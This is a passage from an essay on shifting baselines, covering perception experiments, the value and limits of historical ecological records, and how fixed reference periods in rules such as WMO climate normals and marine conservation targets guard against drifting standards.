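The participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments never learned whether their answers were correct. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dots experiment online with and without feedback after every answer. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% in one step and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people again called more of the ambiguous dots blue, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue than before.

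Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves pressing the "not blue" key more often, assume they have become too strict and try to compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more reluctant to say blue. Neither group kept its original cut-off. With feedback, people even missed some dots that were clearly blue, just as baggage screeners are more likely to miss guns and knives when few bags contain them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of such search tasks, found that feedback increased this reluctance.

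In a second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, people who began with feedback did not show the usual drift when it stopped. But people in the colour experiment drifted even after training with feedback. Training might therefore help to keep a standard steady, but not reliably.

Lyu and colleagues also ran a control experiment and briefly report that having examples to refer to did not influence the shift. This is in some ways a closer test of how a photograph on a museum wall would work than Levari's follow-up, and the result is less hopeful. The two results are compatible if examples help only when they extend the range, but only a direct comparison could establish that.

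For medical screening, Lyu and colleagues propose inserting cases with known answers into a radiologist's normal work and giving feedback on them. A fisheries agency could similarly ask its staff to assess old surveys at regular intervals, then show them how their predecessors rated the same data. This would at least reveal any drift. But in the colour experiments, the researchers had decided where blue began, and only for that reason could they tell participants they were wrong. The agency would have to treat the earlier ratings as correct, and its current staff might have good reasons to disagree with them.

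### Judging other people's bodies

Devine and colleagues looked for the same drift in judgements of body weight, which matter more to people than the colour of a dot. They showed 419 women aged 18 to 28 a series of 800 computer-generated female bodies and asked whether each was overweight. The share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other.

One of the bodies had a body mass index of 23.35, well within the normal range. In the group that saw more and more thin bodies, the share of women who called it overweight rose from 11% to 25%, compared with a rise from 8% to 9% in the other group. The drift was substantial, although three-quarters of the first group still didn't call the body overweight.

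The researchers had also predicted that the women who saw more thin bodies would become more likely to call their own bodies overweight and would see themselves as heavier, but neither prediction held. At the end, the women in that group chose a slightly thinner figure to represent themselves, though this may partly reflect differences between the groups at the start. Perhaps people know their own bodies too well for an hour or so of pictures to matter. In an exploratory analysis, the women whose judgements of others drifted most were more likely to start calling themselves overweight, but Devine and colleagues say this needs replication.

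If the main result holds more widely, people's general categories may drift while their judgements of something they know well stay the same. An angler might change her idea of a good catch in general but still judge her favourite spot by what she has always caught there.

Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the drift is universal, and suggest that it may depend on what people have learned to care about. They point to a later study by Devine's group in which young men's judgements of male bodies shifted when muscular bodies became more common, but not when thin ones did. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in a 2026 conference abstract, *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, that some people, particularly older adults, are not susceptible to the drift.

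This could help explain why older fishers tend to have higher baselines than younger ones. Older fishers saw more fish, but they may also be slower to adjust to seeing fewer. If so, some of the gap would be an age effect.

### From a thousand dots to a declining bay

A participant in the dots experiment sees the whole decline in one sitting. A fishery may take 50 years to decline, and between seasons an angler has time to forget what she caught, talk to other people or read about the bay. Forgetting could make the drift worse, while talking and reading could reduce it. People's idea of normal weather seems to adjust over about five years, so something like this drift may happen outside the laboratory, but that doesn't show the same mechanism is responsible.

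The experiments also leave out generational amnesia. Every participant saw the early dots, so the drift resembles what happens to someone who lives through a change. To study latecomers, researchers could bring in new participants after blue dots had become rare, and give half of them a record of the early dots with the answers people gave at the time. They could repeat this with later groups to see whether the record keeps the category steady across several generations of participants. They could also test whether a record works better when people see it before every judgement or only once at the start.

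Participants in these experiments lost at most a small chance at $10 by letting their standards drift. A skipper who decides that the catch is too low may have to stop fishing and find another way to pay for the boat. Unlike the students looking at dots, she therefore has a reason to persuade herself that the catch is fine. But she also has more reason than they did to keep accurate records and check them.

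The participants also had no reason to argue about what should count as blue. Levari and colleagues acknowledge that some categories ought to change with circumstances. A shopper who finds no yellow bananas should settle for speckled ones, but a radiologist shouldn't start to see tumours in healthy tissue because tumours have become rare. People who disagree about a depleted bay often disagree about which of these cases it resembles. The angler who accepts 20 fish may think she is adjusting sensibly, like the shopper, while the ecologist who shows her the logbooks thinks she is making the radiologist's mistake.

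## The objection that the past is irrelevant

An angler can believe the old logbooks and still refuse to judge the bay by them. She can accept that her grandmother caught 100 fish a day and answer that those were different times. People often call comparisons with the past nostalgic. Nostalgia can simply mean fondness for the past, but calling an argument nostalgic accuses the person making it of preferring the past only because it is past.

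The feeling doesn't prove the charge. A retired fisherman may long for 1957 because he was young and newly married then, but his logbook may still be accurate. We can test the charge by changing the date. Suppose the granddaughter learned that the figure of 100 fish came from a well-managed bay along the coast last summer. If she would find it just as impressive, its age isn't why she cares about it.

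Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012), in *Past Imperfect*, a history of ecological baselines in North America, write that conservation almost always involves nostalgic claims. They think conservationists need history as a guide, but they also think that baselines make poor targets. The argument for ignoring an old level runs roughly as follows:

1. Conditions have changed since people made the record.
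2. Nobody can restore the past, or it was worse in other ways.
3. So the old level is no standard for judging the present.

The objection's premises are often true, but its conclusion follows only if a standard must be fully achievable today and come from a time that was good overall, and neither requirement is obvious.

### Changed conditions

*Ecological restoration in the light of ecological history* (2009) argues that climate change has been shifting many restoration targets for centuries or millennia, and that many historical targets will be unsustainable in the coming decades. Even in a stable climate, a single figure may not describe the past. Alagona and colleagues give the example of the steelhead of southern California, a form of rainbow trout that migrates to the sea and returns to spawn. In the most productive streams, the number of spawning fish may have varied by a factor of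 up to 100,000, so officials setting a recovery target could justify almost any number by choosing the right year.

However, "conditions have changed" may be just another way to describe the decline. Steelhead became rare largely because people altered their spawning streams, for instance by building dams. A water company that dismissed the old counts because the river now has dams would be treating a cause of the decline as a reason to ignore it. A warmer climate is a better reason to lower the standard, because stream managers can't reverse it.

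Suppose warmer water alone would have cut the catch in the granddaughter's bay from 100 fish to 60, and overfishing cut it further to 20. A standard of 100 would then be too high, but she would still be catching only a third of what the bay could provide. Cara Nelson, of the University of Montana, similarly describes the aim of restoration as the condition a system would have been in without the degradation. This aim takes account of changed conditions, but nobody ever recorded a catch of 60, so someone has to estimate it.

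Ecologists can sometimes avoid estimating past conditions by comparing a damaged site with a similar one nearby that people have disturbed less. This comparison isn't nostalgic, since both sites exist now. But it requires a less disturbed site, and if people have overfished every bay on the coast, old records may be the only evidence of better conditions.

### A past that nobody can restore

Some restoration ecologists have concluded that they should give up on the past and design ecosystems for future conditions. Alagona and colleagues agree that nobody can rewind history, but object that this approach leaves managers with no guidance on their goals. Their objection seems too strong, because managers could ask what people need, such as clean water or protection from floods. A better reason to keep consulting history is that people are unlikely to ask for something they don't know they have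 lost.

Alagona and colleagues also make a political argument, which is more convincing. If restoration becomes a technical matter of soil chemistry and water flow, residents have little to contribute. But they know how the place has changed, and this gives them a way to take part in decisions about it. They won't necessarily want the oldest landscape back. Mining communities have often objected to restoration plans that would remove every sign of the mine, because the mine is part of their history.

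Higgs, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *The changing role of history in restoration ecology*, accept that rapid change has cast doubt on the ideal of fidelity to the past, but argue that historical knowledge is still vital for interpreting an ecosystem, recognising what earlier events have left behind and choosing how to intervene. Case and Hallett (2021) likewise distinguish historical fidelity, the extent to which restorers take their goals from an ecosystem's past, from knowledge of that past. The impossibility of restoring the past is an argument against fidelity, but it does little to show that historical knowledge is useless.

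The Mannahatta Project in New York used history without trying to restore the past. Eric Sanderson and his colleagues started from a British military map of 1782 and spent a decade modelling Manhattan as it was before Henry Hudson arrived. New Yorkers could type in their address and see what had once stood on their block. Sanderson wrote that the aim was never to return the island to that state, and the organisers used the images to start discussions about rooftop gardens, cleaner water and more green space. Alagona and colleagues consider this a much more viable approach than trying to recreate one moment in the past. They don't report whether the project changed what New Yorkers wanted, though the old maps in the Trossachs experiment did change some people's preferences.

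### A past that was worse in other ways

A neighbour might point out that the grandmother fished without a radio, earned very little and lost a brother at sea. Even if this is true, those hardships did not produce the old catches. The granddaughter can want both those catches and a modern lifeboat, unless having one means giving up the other. The objection therefore works only where the good part of the past depended on the bad part.

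Alagona and colleagues note that early settlers and explorers in North America may in some cases have seen unusually abundant wildlife, because Indigenous people had been hunting and gathering less in the preceding decades. If so, some famous descriptions of plenty record the results of a disruption to those people's lives, and would be a poor guide to how much wildlife an inhabited landscape can normally support.

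Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, describe how colonisers used the idea of pristine nature to justify taking land, and portrayed the Indigenous people who lived there as primitive, lazy or destructive. People can still use a baseline that leaves out a place's inhabitants as an excuse to remove them.

This is a serious objection to some baselines, but the remedy is more accurate history. Alleway and colleagues argue that most biodiversity loss came from people taking over places that Indigenous communities had used sustainably, and then using those places more intensively. A baseline that includes those communities compares two ways of using a place, whereas a "pristine" baseline compares use with no use. The first comparison might lead a government to restrict industrial fishing in a bay, while the second might lead it to ban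 everyone from the bay.

Alleway and colleagues want to keep the idea of shifting baselines but rethink it as a "connective concept" that people in different fields can use together. They want to extend it to public health and law, and want researchers to treat Indigenous knowledge as evidence. This should make baselines fairer and more complete, but it may also make it harder to agree on a single figure, which is a disadvantage when setting quotas.

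### Choosing among several pasts

Anyone who wants to restore an ecosystem to a past state has to choose a period. North American conservationists have usually chosen the one just before European contact, but people had been changing the continent for thousands of years by then. Further south, in the Darién region of Panama, researchers found ash and maize pollen from about 4,000 years ago in a jungle that people had believed untouched. Supporters of Pleistocene rewilding would go back about 13,000 years and bring in African and Asian animals to stand in for mammoths and sabre-toothed cats. In Europe, which had no single disruption comparable to European contact in the Americas, restorers tend to aim for landscapes that include a long history of farming and settlement.

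Alagona and colleagues conclude that all such targets are arbitrary because ecosystems have always changed. This goes a little too far. A researcher who wants to know what a fishery did to a bay should start before the fishery opened, and one studying the effects of a dam should start before it was built. These are good reasons for choosing a starting date, though they don't make the conditions on that date ideal.

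Researchers can also publish the whole series. Suppose the average catch in the bay was 60 fish a day in 1930, 100 in 1950, 50 in 1980 and 20 now. The loss is 80% measured from 1950 and 67% measured from 1930. With all four figures, readers can see that the catch is down from every earlier date, though the size of the loss depends on the starting date. For a population as variable as the steelhead, the choice of starting year could determine whether a comparison of two years shows a decline or an increase, which would make the comparison nearly worthless.

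### What the surviving records leave out

Choosing the right period helps little if the evidence about it is poor. In the 1920s, the naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton estimated that North America had 65 million bison before European contact, and called this a "safe estimate". He combined explorers' accounts with the number of livestock the same land supported in his own day, then extended the result over the whole area where bison were thought to have lived.

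For example, a naturalist might find that good pasture supports 10 animals per square kilometre and multiply that by the species' range of 6 million square kilometres to get a population of 60 million. But if half the range was poor land that supported only 2 animals per square kilometre, the true figure was 36 million. Alagona and colleagues list uneven density, Indigenous hunting and the political purposes for which explorers often wrote among the factors that such estimates ignored. Estimates like Seton's nevertheless helped persuade people that North America had once held almost unimaginable numbers of animals.

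Weak evidence can still lead to major decisions. Written sources on the desert tortoise of the American Southwest are vague, so the biologist Kristin Berry relied heavily on interviews about how common it used to be. A few colleagues doubted the interviews, but most came to agree that the tortoise's density had fallen by up to 90% in some areas. Partly as a result, the US government designated 6.4 million acres of the Mojave Desert, an area about the size of Massachusetts, as critical habitat for it.

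Many records err in the same direction because people write down what impresses them. The Key West photographs are one example, and travellers had little reason to describe an ordinary sea. In *Gaining Perspective on What We've Lost* (2012), Al-Abdulrazzak, Naidoo and colleagues tested whether readers at least interpret such descriptions in the same way. They used 50 passages about marine life in the Persian Gulf, the Falkland Islands and the Raja Ampat islands of Indonesia, written between 1330 and 1940. They removed names and dates so that readers would not assume that older passages described greater abundance, then asked people online to rate each species on a five-step scale from "abundant" to "absent".

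The 40 readers with usable answers agreed fairly well. Two measures of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, were 0.74 and 0.83. A third, Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.41. The researchers attribute the low figure to uneven use of the scale, since 73% of the answers were "common" or "abundant".

Agreement between readers can't on its own show that conclusions from anecdotes are valid, though Al-Abdulrazzak and colleagues suggest it can stand in for validity. If a sailor exaggerated, 40 people could agree on what he wrote and all be wrong about the sea. The scale is also biased, because it defined a species as abundant if the account contained no evidence of human use or of decline. A writer who simply didn't mention fishing could therefore make a species look plentiful. Many anecdotes together are more reliable than one, as the researchers say, but only to the extent that the writers made different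 mistakes. If a thousand travellers all described their most astonishing day, the average would still be too high.

### Photographs that prove nothing

Museums often put a photograph next to a claim about the past, and the photograph can make the claim more believable without supporting it. In *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims*, Cardwell, Henkel and colleagues (2016) asked 89 students to pretend to give food to some unfamiliar animals, such as the shoebill, and to take food from others. The students did this with beans and two containers while the animals' names appeared on a screen. Soon afterwards they saw each name again, half the time with a photograph of the animal, and judged whether the statement "I gave food to this animal" was true.

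None of the photographs showed an animal eating, so they contained no information about what the student had done. Yet they made students more likely to accept both false statements (54% with a photograph, 47% without) and true ones (57% with, 51% without). The photographs did not make students better at telling true from false.

In a larger online experiment, photographs had no detectable effect on belief in the less pleasant statement "I took food from this animal". In another version, with healthy and unhealthy food, photographs increased belief only in the statement about healthy food. Cardwell and colleagues think that people mistake the pleasant ease that a picture gives them for a sign that the claim is true.

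If the same thing happens in museums, an old picture of a grouper could help visitors believe that the bay was once full of fish, although it shows only that someone caught a grouper. It might do less to make them believe that the harbour stank of sewage. The effects were small, and the researchers had deliberately made the task so hard that students could barely remember what they had done. But most visitors have no memory of a bay in 1950, and Cardwell and colleagues found stronger effects for unfamiliar animals than for familiar ones.

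### Memories that flatter the past

Alagona and colleagues trace complaints about declining fish in North America back four centuries. Alleway and colleagues quote H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official who reported in 1903 on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was unchanged or falling. Opinion varied steadily with the fishers' age, and he took this as a sign of what was happening to the cod. A sceptic could reply that older people always think things were better before.

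The sceptic has good evidence in at least one area. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) reports that people in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, and have believed it for at least 70 years. But when surveys asked people to describe the morality of their contemporaries, the answers did not get worse over the years. If people had become less kind and honest, we would expect the later answers to be worse.

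Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to two biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good behaviour, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. As this explanation predicts, the sense of decline weakened, vanished or reversed when participants judged people they knew well, or times before they were born.

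This is the opposite of a shifted baseline, because people with this illusion think the past was better than the present, although the two were much the same. An accurate record would lower their estimate of the past instead of raising it.

The surveys may not settle the question, however. If people had slowly become less honest and come to expect less honesty, they might have given the same ratings every year. Behaviour might also have improved while people became stricter, like the participants who rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare. Questions about particular acts are less prone to this problem than general ratings. Fisheries researchers have less of this problem because the weight of landed cod doesn't depend on what people expect.

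The illusion of moral decline gives good reason to distrust a memory of better days that no record supports, but not to distrust a record made at the time by someone with no reason to falsify it. People accused of nostalgia often have both a memory and a record, and they would do better to rely on the record.

### Appeals to the past and political views

Baldwin and Lammers (2016), in *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, suggested that appeals to the past could help win conservatives' support for environmental causes. They argued that conservatives focus more on the past than liberals do, and that environmental messages put them off by emphasizing the future. Across six studies, they found that comparisons with the past largely eliminated the gap between liberals and conservatives in attitudes to the environment. In one test, described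 in Scientific American, they gave people 50 cents to divide between two fictional climate charities. Conservatives gave more to the charity that promised to restore a healthier Earth than to the one that promised to prevent future damage.

*The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* (Stanley, Klas and colleagues, 2021) repeated one of the six studies with larger samples in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw 14 pairs of photographs, each showing a healthy environment and a degraded one. Half of the participants saw the pairs labelled "past" and "present", and the rest saw the same pairs labelled "present" and "future". The paper also reports two attempts by Kim and colleagues to repeat another of the original studies, which used written messages.

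| Study | Participants | Whether comparisons with the past narrowed the political gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and Lammers, photographs | Fewer than about 220, judging by the size of the replications | Yes, in general environmental attitudes |
| Stanley and colleagues, United States | 535 | On one of six ratings, with an effect that explained 0.9% of the variation |
| Stanley and colleagues, United Kingdom | 1,102 | Slightly on one of seven ratings (0.4% of the variation), with no significant gain among conservatives |
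| Kim and colleagues, written messages | 538 and 541 | No |

Certainty that climate change is happening was the only rating that changed in both countries. In the American study, the 280 people at or to the right of the political midpoint were more certain if they had seen the labels "past" and "present". But the labels didn't measurably change how conservatives felt about climate policies or personal sacrifices, or whether they agreed to sign a petition. In the British study, the labels made a significant difference only to 39 people at the far left of the scale, who were less certain after comparisons with the past. Stanley and colleagues describe this as a backfire effect, but with so few people and so many tests it could easily be chance.

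The original effect is therefore probably much weaker than it first seemed, if it exists at all. Nostalgia is a doubtful explanation for it. In the American sample, conservatives were no more nostalgic than liberals (the correlation was −0.03), and nostalgia did not account for the difference in certainty. Conservatives were surer that the changes in the photographs had happened than that they would happen, and this helped to explain the effect. On this reading, the past persuaded some people because it was better evidence than a forecast, but this result comes from only one sample.

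The replications do not show that historical records fail to persuade conservatives. Stanley and colleagues showed every group the same photographs of damage, labeled as either past or future. Because no group went without photographs, the studies could only compare the two labels. The photographs also weren't serving as historical records, since at least one of the labels had to be false.

### A target, a proof and a measure

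The strength of the objection depends on how people use a record, and it is strongest when they use the record as a target. If the granddaughter argues that the bay should yield 100 fish a day because it did in 1950, her neighbour can fairly reply that the water is warmer now and that 1950 was only one year among many. The old level may still be a good target, but the date alone doesn't make it one. She would need to show that the level is still achievable and worth what it would take to restore.

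The record can also prove that something is possible. Someone who says the bay was never any good for fishing is wrong if people once caught 100 fish a day there. In southern Australia, hardly anyone knew that extensive oyster reefs had once existed until researchers documented their loss. Alleway and colleagues report that this history helped justify public and private funding, and that plans totalled more than 40 restoration projects across five states by 2023. Alleway co-wrote the historical research, so she is not a neutral judge of its influence, and other arguments probably helped too. The restorers needed the history mainly to show that oysters could form reefs there, and they didn't have to recreate any particular year.

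Changed conditions weaken this kind of proof but don't always defeat it. The bay may now be too warm for the species that filled it in 1950. The old catches may also have been temporary, because the first people to fish a bay heavily can live for years off large old fish that took decades to grow. In that case the logbooks would prove that the bay once held many fish, but not that it could yield 100 a day indefinitely.

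The objection barely weakens the record as a measure of how fast conditions have changed. The granddaughter can calculate that catches fell by 80% in two working lives without wanting to live in 1950 or believing that anyone can restore its conditions. Even if warmer water caused part of the fall, catches still fell by 80%. Researchers studying snapper in eastern Australia used old records this way when they reconstructed catches from up to 60 years before the existing stock assessment began.

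Biased records are a greater threat to this use than nostalgia. If the grandmother wrote down only her good days and her true average was 50 fish a day, the fall was 60% rather than 80%. The granddaughter could correct for this as McClenachan did, by comparing her own good days with her grandmother's. If the 80% figure is right and catches keep falling at the same rate, her own granddaughter will start out catching 4 fish a day.

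## Historical baselines written into rules

If an agency's rules name a historical baseline, its officials have to go back to it every time they write a report, whereas a museum visitor can look at an old photograph once and forget it. Suppose a fishery board for the granddaughter's bay had to compare each year's catch with the 1950 catch of 100 fish a day. The board would still be making that comparison after everyone who had read the logbooks had retired. The evidence on whether such rules work comes from individual cases, because the available studies don't compare institutions that have them with similar ones that don't.

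### Three reference periods for one climate

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, describes normal weather with 30-year averages called climate normals. These used to cover periods that didn't overlap, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. According to the organization's guidance, WMO's congress redefined the standard normal in 2015 as the average for the most recent 30-year period ending in a year that ends in 0, so the normal now moves forward every ten years. This suits electricity companies forecasting peak demand and farmers choosing when to plant, who need to know what the climate is like now.

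WMO also kept 1961–1990 as a fixed period for measuring long-term change. PreventionWeb reported that the proposal would keep this period until there was "a compelling scientific case for changing it". For the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, WMO compares each year with 1850–1900. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* puts 2020 at about 1.2°C above that baseline.

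The choice of reference period greatly affects how warm a month or year looks. TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data* gives an example from Copernicus, the European climate service. January 2021 was 0.43°C above the 1981–2010 average but only 0.24°C above the 1991–2020 average, a drop of over two-fifths.

If warming is steady, a moving normal hides nearly all of it. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.02°C a year from 1961 onwards. A year then differs from the average of a reference period by 0.02°C for each year since the period's midpoint. The midpoint of 1991–2020 is 2005.5, so 2030 would be 0.02 × 24.5, or about 0.5°C, above normal. The table extends this example and assumes that 1961–1990 was 0.3°C warmer than 1850–1900.

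| Year | Above the latest normal | Above 1961–1990 | Above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5°C (1991–2020) | 1.1°C | 1.4°C |
| 2060 | 0.5°C (2021–2050) | 1.7°C | 2.0°C |
| 2090 | 0.5°C (2051–2080) | 2.3°C | 2.6°C |

Someone who saw only the second column would think the climate had stopped changing. WMO avoids this mistake by keeping the fixed periods alongside the moving one. The public can still confuse the periods. When the normals changed, Nina Kirchner and Alasdair Skelton warned on Stockholm University's website that communicators would have to make clear that the 1.5-degree goal refers to 1850–1900, not to any of the normals.

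The fixed periods have worked well as a measure. The public's idea of normal weather seems to adjust within about five years, but climate scientists still report warming against the nineteenth century because their procedures require it, whether or not anyone remembers the weather then. Governments also have a reason to notice if anyone changes the period. In the example above, moving the baseline for the 1.5-degree goal from 1850–1900 to 1961–1990 would allow another 0.3°C of warming.

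Even this baseline starts late, since factories had been burning coal for decades by 1850. And although a stable baseline lets WMO report accurately that the world has passed a limit, WMO can't enforce that limit.

### A recent baseline for the Dogger Bank

The Dogger Bank is a sandbank of 17,600 square kilometres about 100 kilometres off north-east England. The Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC) based its objectives for the British part on just ten years of data. Plumeridge and Roberts (2017), in *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, compared that baseline with records going back to the eighteenth century.

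Plumeridge and Roberts rely mainly on evidence that fishermen and merchants gave to official inquiries between the 1860s and the 1890s. D. Crawford, a fish merchant, testified that boats had once caught 150 or 200 stone of halibut in a day (a stone is about 6.4 kilograms), but might now fish for six days to get 100. Plumeridge and Roberts calculate that the daily catch fell by 89% to 92% in about 20 years, after sail trawlers arrived on the bank. In 1840, a single boat could catch about 1.2 tonnes of halibut in a day, whereas recorded landings from the area averaged 2.1 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2009.

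The size of the decline is less certain than these numbers suggest. The modern figures leave out foreign boats that landed their fish abroad. For cod, Plumeridge and Roberts give a fall of 98% since 1913 in one place and 84% in another. They acknowledge that the line fishermen of the 1860s had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted the government to restrict trawling. But witnesses from different ports described similar losses, and trawlermen, who had no such motive in the 1860s, later complained of falling catches too.

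The first inquiry suggests that requiring officials to consult a record doesn't ensure that they draw the right conclusion. The commissioners heard about the collapse of the line fishery directly from the people involved, but they decided that the supply of fish wasn't shrinking, because total landings were still rising. Suppose 10 boats land 2 tonnes each, and some years later 30 boats land 1 tonne each. The total has risen from 20 tonnes to 30, although each boat catches half as much. A rule therefore has to specify what to measure as well as which year to compare it with.

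The British objectives for the bank include restoring its diversity and "typical species". If officials identify typical species only from recent surveys, they will mostly list those that can survive trawling. Plumeridge and Roberts conclude that the objectives are far too modest and that only historical data can supply a proper baseline.

Plumeridge and Roberts are right that JNCC's baseline was recent, but the old testimony would not have fitted the rule very well. According to JNCC's *Dogger Bank MPA*, the site protects the sandbank habitat, and most of the testimony concerns fish. Plumeridge and Roberts think that protected areas should cover fish as well, which is a reasonable argument for changing the rule. The earliest samples of seabed animals they found come from the 1920s, when steam trawlers had already worked the bank for decades. Those samples would still have helped, since large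 populations of two kinds of clam had disappeared from parts of the bank by 1950.

It is also unclear whether anyone at JNCC had a shifted baseline. Jones objects that the study found no difference between more and less experienced people, and thinks this result fits change blindness better. Even change blindness may be too strong a conclusion, because Plumeridge and Roberts didn't interview the officials. The officials may have known about the halibut but thought they could defend only objectives based on modern surveys, which would have had the same effect on the objectives.

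JNCC has since issued new advice on the site, *Supplementary Advice on Conservation Objectives for Dogger Bank Special Area of Conservation* (2022). The Marine Management Organisation, which regulates fishing in English waters, has consulted on measures to manage fishing at the site. Its *Dogger Bank SAC Decision Document* cites a legal duty to avoid the deterioration of protected habitats. Such a duty needs no historical record, but it can prevent further decline without requiring anyone to restore what was already lost.

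### Degraded conditions in law

In *Recovering what?*, Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill use the term "institutional" shifting baseline syndrome for cases where policies and laws treat a degraded state of nature as the reference point. One of their examples is the UK's Environment Act 2021, whose targets are to halt the decline in species abundance by 2030 and then raise it to 10% above its 2030 level by 2042. If an index of abundance stood at 100 in 2022 and fell to 92 by 2030, a 10% rise would bring it back to about 101. The government could then report 12 years of recovery even though abundance had barely risen since 2022, and the calculation would leave out the losses of the twentieth century.

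Research that uses a damaged baseline can also influence decisions. Plumeridge and Roberts describe a study of scallop dredging off the Welsh coast, which found that the seabed recovered quickly and helped persuade officials to reopen part of a protected area. Boats had dredged the study area commercially only five years earlier, so the study could show only how fast an already damaged seabed returned to its damaged state. In *Behind the headlines*, Sheehan and Attrill (2025) compare this kind of problem to measuring a bulldozer's effect on a flower bed that bulldozers have already driven over.

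### Targets on English bird reserves

If institutions pass on shifted baselines, the people who set targets may have them too. Jones found some evidence against this when she interviewed 44 reserve managers in England, both staff and volunteers. She asked them to set targets for six bird species while leaving room for other wildlife, and their experience made no significant difference to the targets. Three of the species had declined nationally, including the nightingale, down 93% since 1967, and the other three had increased.

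Jones compared colleagues from the same reserve, which left 18 pairs. On average, the more experienced member of each pair had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier, and the less experienced member 7 years earlier. If baselines had shifted, the more experienced members should have set higher targets for declining birds and lower targets for birds that had become more common.

Jones found one hint of a generational difference. More experienced people gave the nuthatch, which has become much more common, a higher priority than newer colleagues did, perhaps because they still thought of it as the scarcer bird they first knew. But she found no such effect for the three other species she could test, so this may be chance.

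These people all watched birds at least weekly, and noticing change is part of their job. Jones also cites a survey of 54 coral reef experts in Florida, only 17% of whom said they relied on their own perceptions over other data when making decisions. This suggests that professional routines can stop baselines from shifting from one generation of staff to the next.

But colleagues can also agree because they share the same shifted baseline. Jones compared their targets with each other, not with historical numbers for each reserve. The national figures for the declining species start in 1967, but the average veteran arrived in about 1994, so both members of a pair could have missed the same early losses. If a reserve's own counts began in 1990, everyone who relied on them would set targets from the same late starting point.

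The sample was also small. Jones estimated that any true difference would be too slight to matter, but she based that estimate on differences among at most 18 pairs, and those differences are uncertain. Her study gives some reason to doubt that target-setters forget more with each generation, but it can't show whether their targets are ambitious enough.

### Believing that a law has worked

A rule can also change what people think is happening. *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* (Lovell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports on interviews with 40 fishers and divers on the Caribbean islands of Montserrat, Antigua and Barbuda in January 2016. People with more than 30 years' experience named about six kinds of animal as depleted on average, while those with less than 15 years named fewer than one. As in Harbin, the difference was related to experience rather than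 age. Several people described the reefs of 20 or 30 years earlier as pristine, although historical sources suggest that some species had declined long before.

Many of the interviewees also believed that animals had begun to recover because of new laws. Lovell and colleagues call this the policy placebo effect, meaning that people see a recovery after a law is passed, before the law could reasonably have produced one. Lovell and colleagues compare how long the laws had been in force with how long the animals take to produce a new generation:

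| Animal | Saw an increase | First protection | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea turtles | 50% | 2002 on Montserrat, 2013 on Antigua and Barbuda | 20–50 years |
| Parrotfish | 25% | 2013 | 3 years |
| Lobster | 15% | 2013 | 4–10 years |
| Grouper | 15% | 2013 | 8–11 years |
| Conch | 5% | 2013 | 5 years |

The authorities had also been slow to enforce the new fishing rules, which makes a rapid recovery even less likely. Lovell and colleagues had not expected the effect and can only speculate about its cause. People may have underestimated how long recovery takes, or the well-publicised laws may have led to wishful thinking. Fishers may also have reported a recovery, whether or not they believed it, hoping the government would lift the restrictions.

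The evidence for a placebo effect is suggestive but incomplete. A population can grow in less than a generation if people stop killing the adults, because the spared animals are still there to be seen the next year. Lovell and colleagues had no counts from before and after the laws, and the sources they list for the animals' condition date from 2013 or earlier, so they can't rule out a small increase by 2016. The claim is most convincing for slow-growing animals such as grouper and least convincing for parrotfish, which had been protected for about one generation.

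If the effect is real, people who think the turtles have recovered may stop supporting protection, or they may trust the managers more and accept stricter rules. Regular counts would limit the damage in the first case, because residents could check whether a law had worked instead of assuming that it had because it exists.

### What a rule adds and how it fails

A rule mainly adds repetition. The people who saw old maps of the Trossachs or pictures of measles saw them once, whereas climate scientists compare every year with the same period. They don't have to find the baseline striking to use it, and new staff take it on as part of the job.

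A rule can also make people explain why they depart from it. Suppose that when the average catch in the bay falls below 40% of the baseline, the fishery board must either close it or publish its reasons for keeping the bay open. The members' idea of a good catch may still drift, as people's idea of blue did in the dots experiment. But they can't lower the standard without leaving a record of the decision, and the granddaughter can challenge their reasons. The WMO's fixed period has a similar protection, since anyone who wants to replace it is expected to make a scientific case.

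The effect of such a rule depends on the baseline's starting date. With a baseline of 100 fish from 1950, the board must act when catches fall below 40. With a baseline of 50 from 1980, the threshold drops to 20, and today's catch of 20 would just meet it. Anyone drafting reporting duties for decisions made with AI would also have to choose a starting date.

Revising the baseline can make a rule useless even if everyone obeys it. Suppose the board replaces its baseline every ten years with the average of the previous 30, as WMO does with its normals, and catches fall by 2% a year. The catch is lowest relative to the baseline just before each update, but even then it is about 60% of the baseline. It never gets near the 40% limit, so the board never has to close the fishery or explain why it stays open, even when the bay is almost empty. The board could still use a moving average to predict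 next season's catch, but it would need a fixed baseline to judge the state of the bay.

Finally, the board may have a good baseline but not use it. It might stop counting fish to save money, or ignore the limit because nobody can penalise the board. The rule could then do harm if residents assume, as some of the Caribbean fishers may have done, that the bay must be recovering because there is a law to protect it.

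## Records of human decision-making before AI

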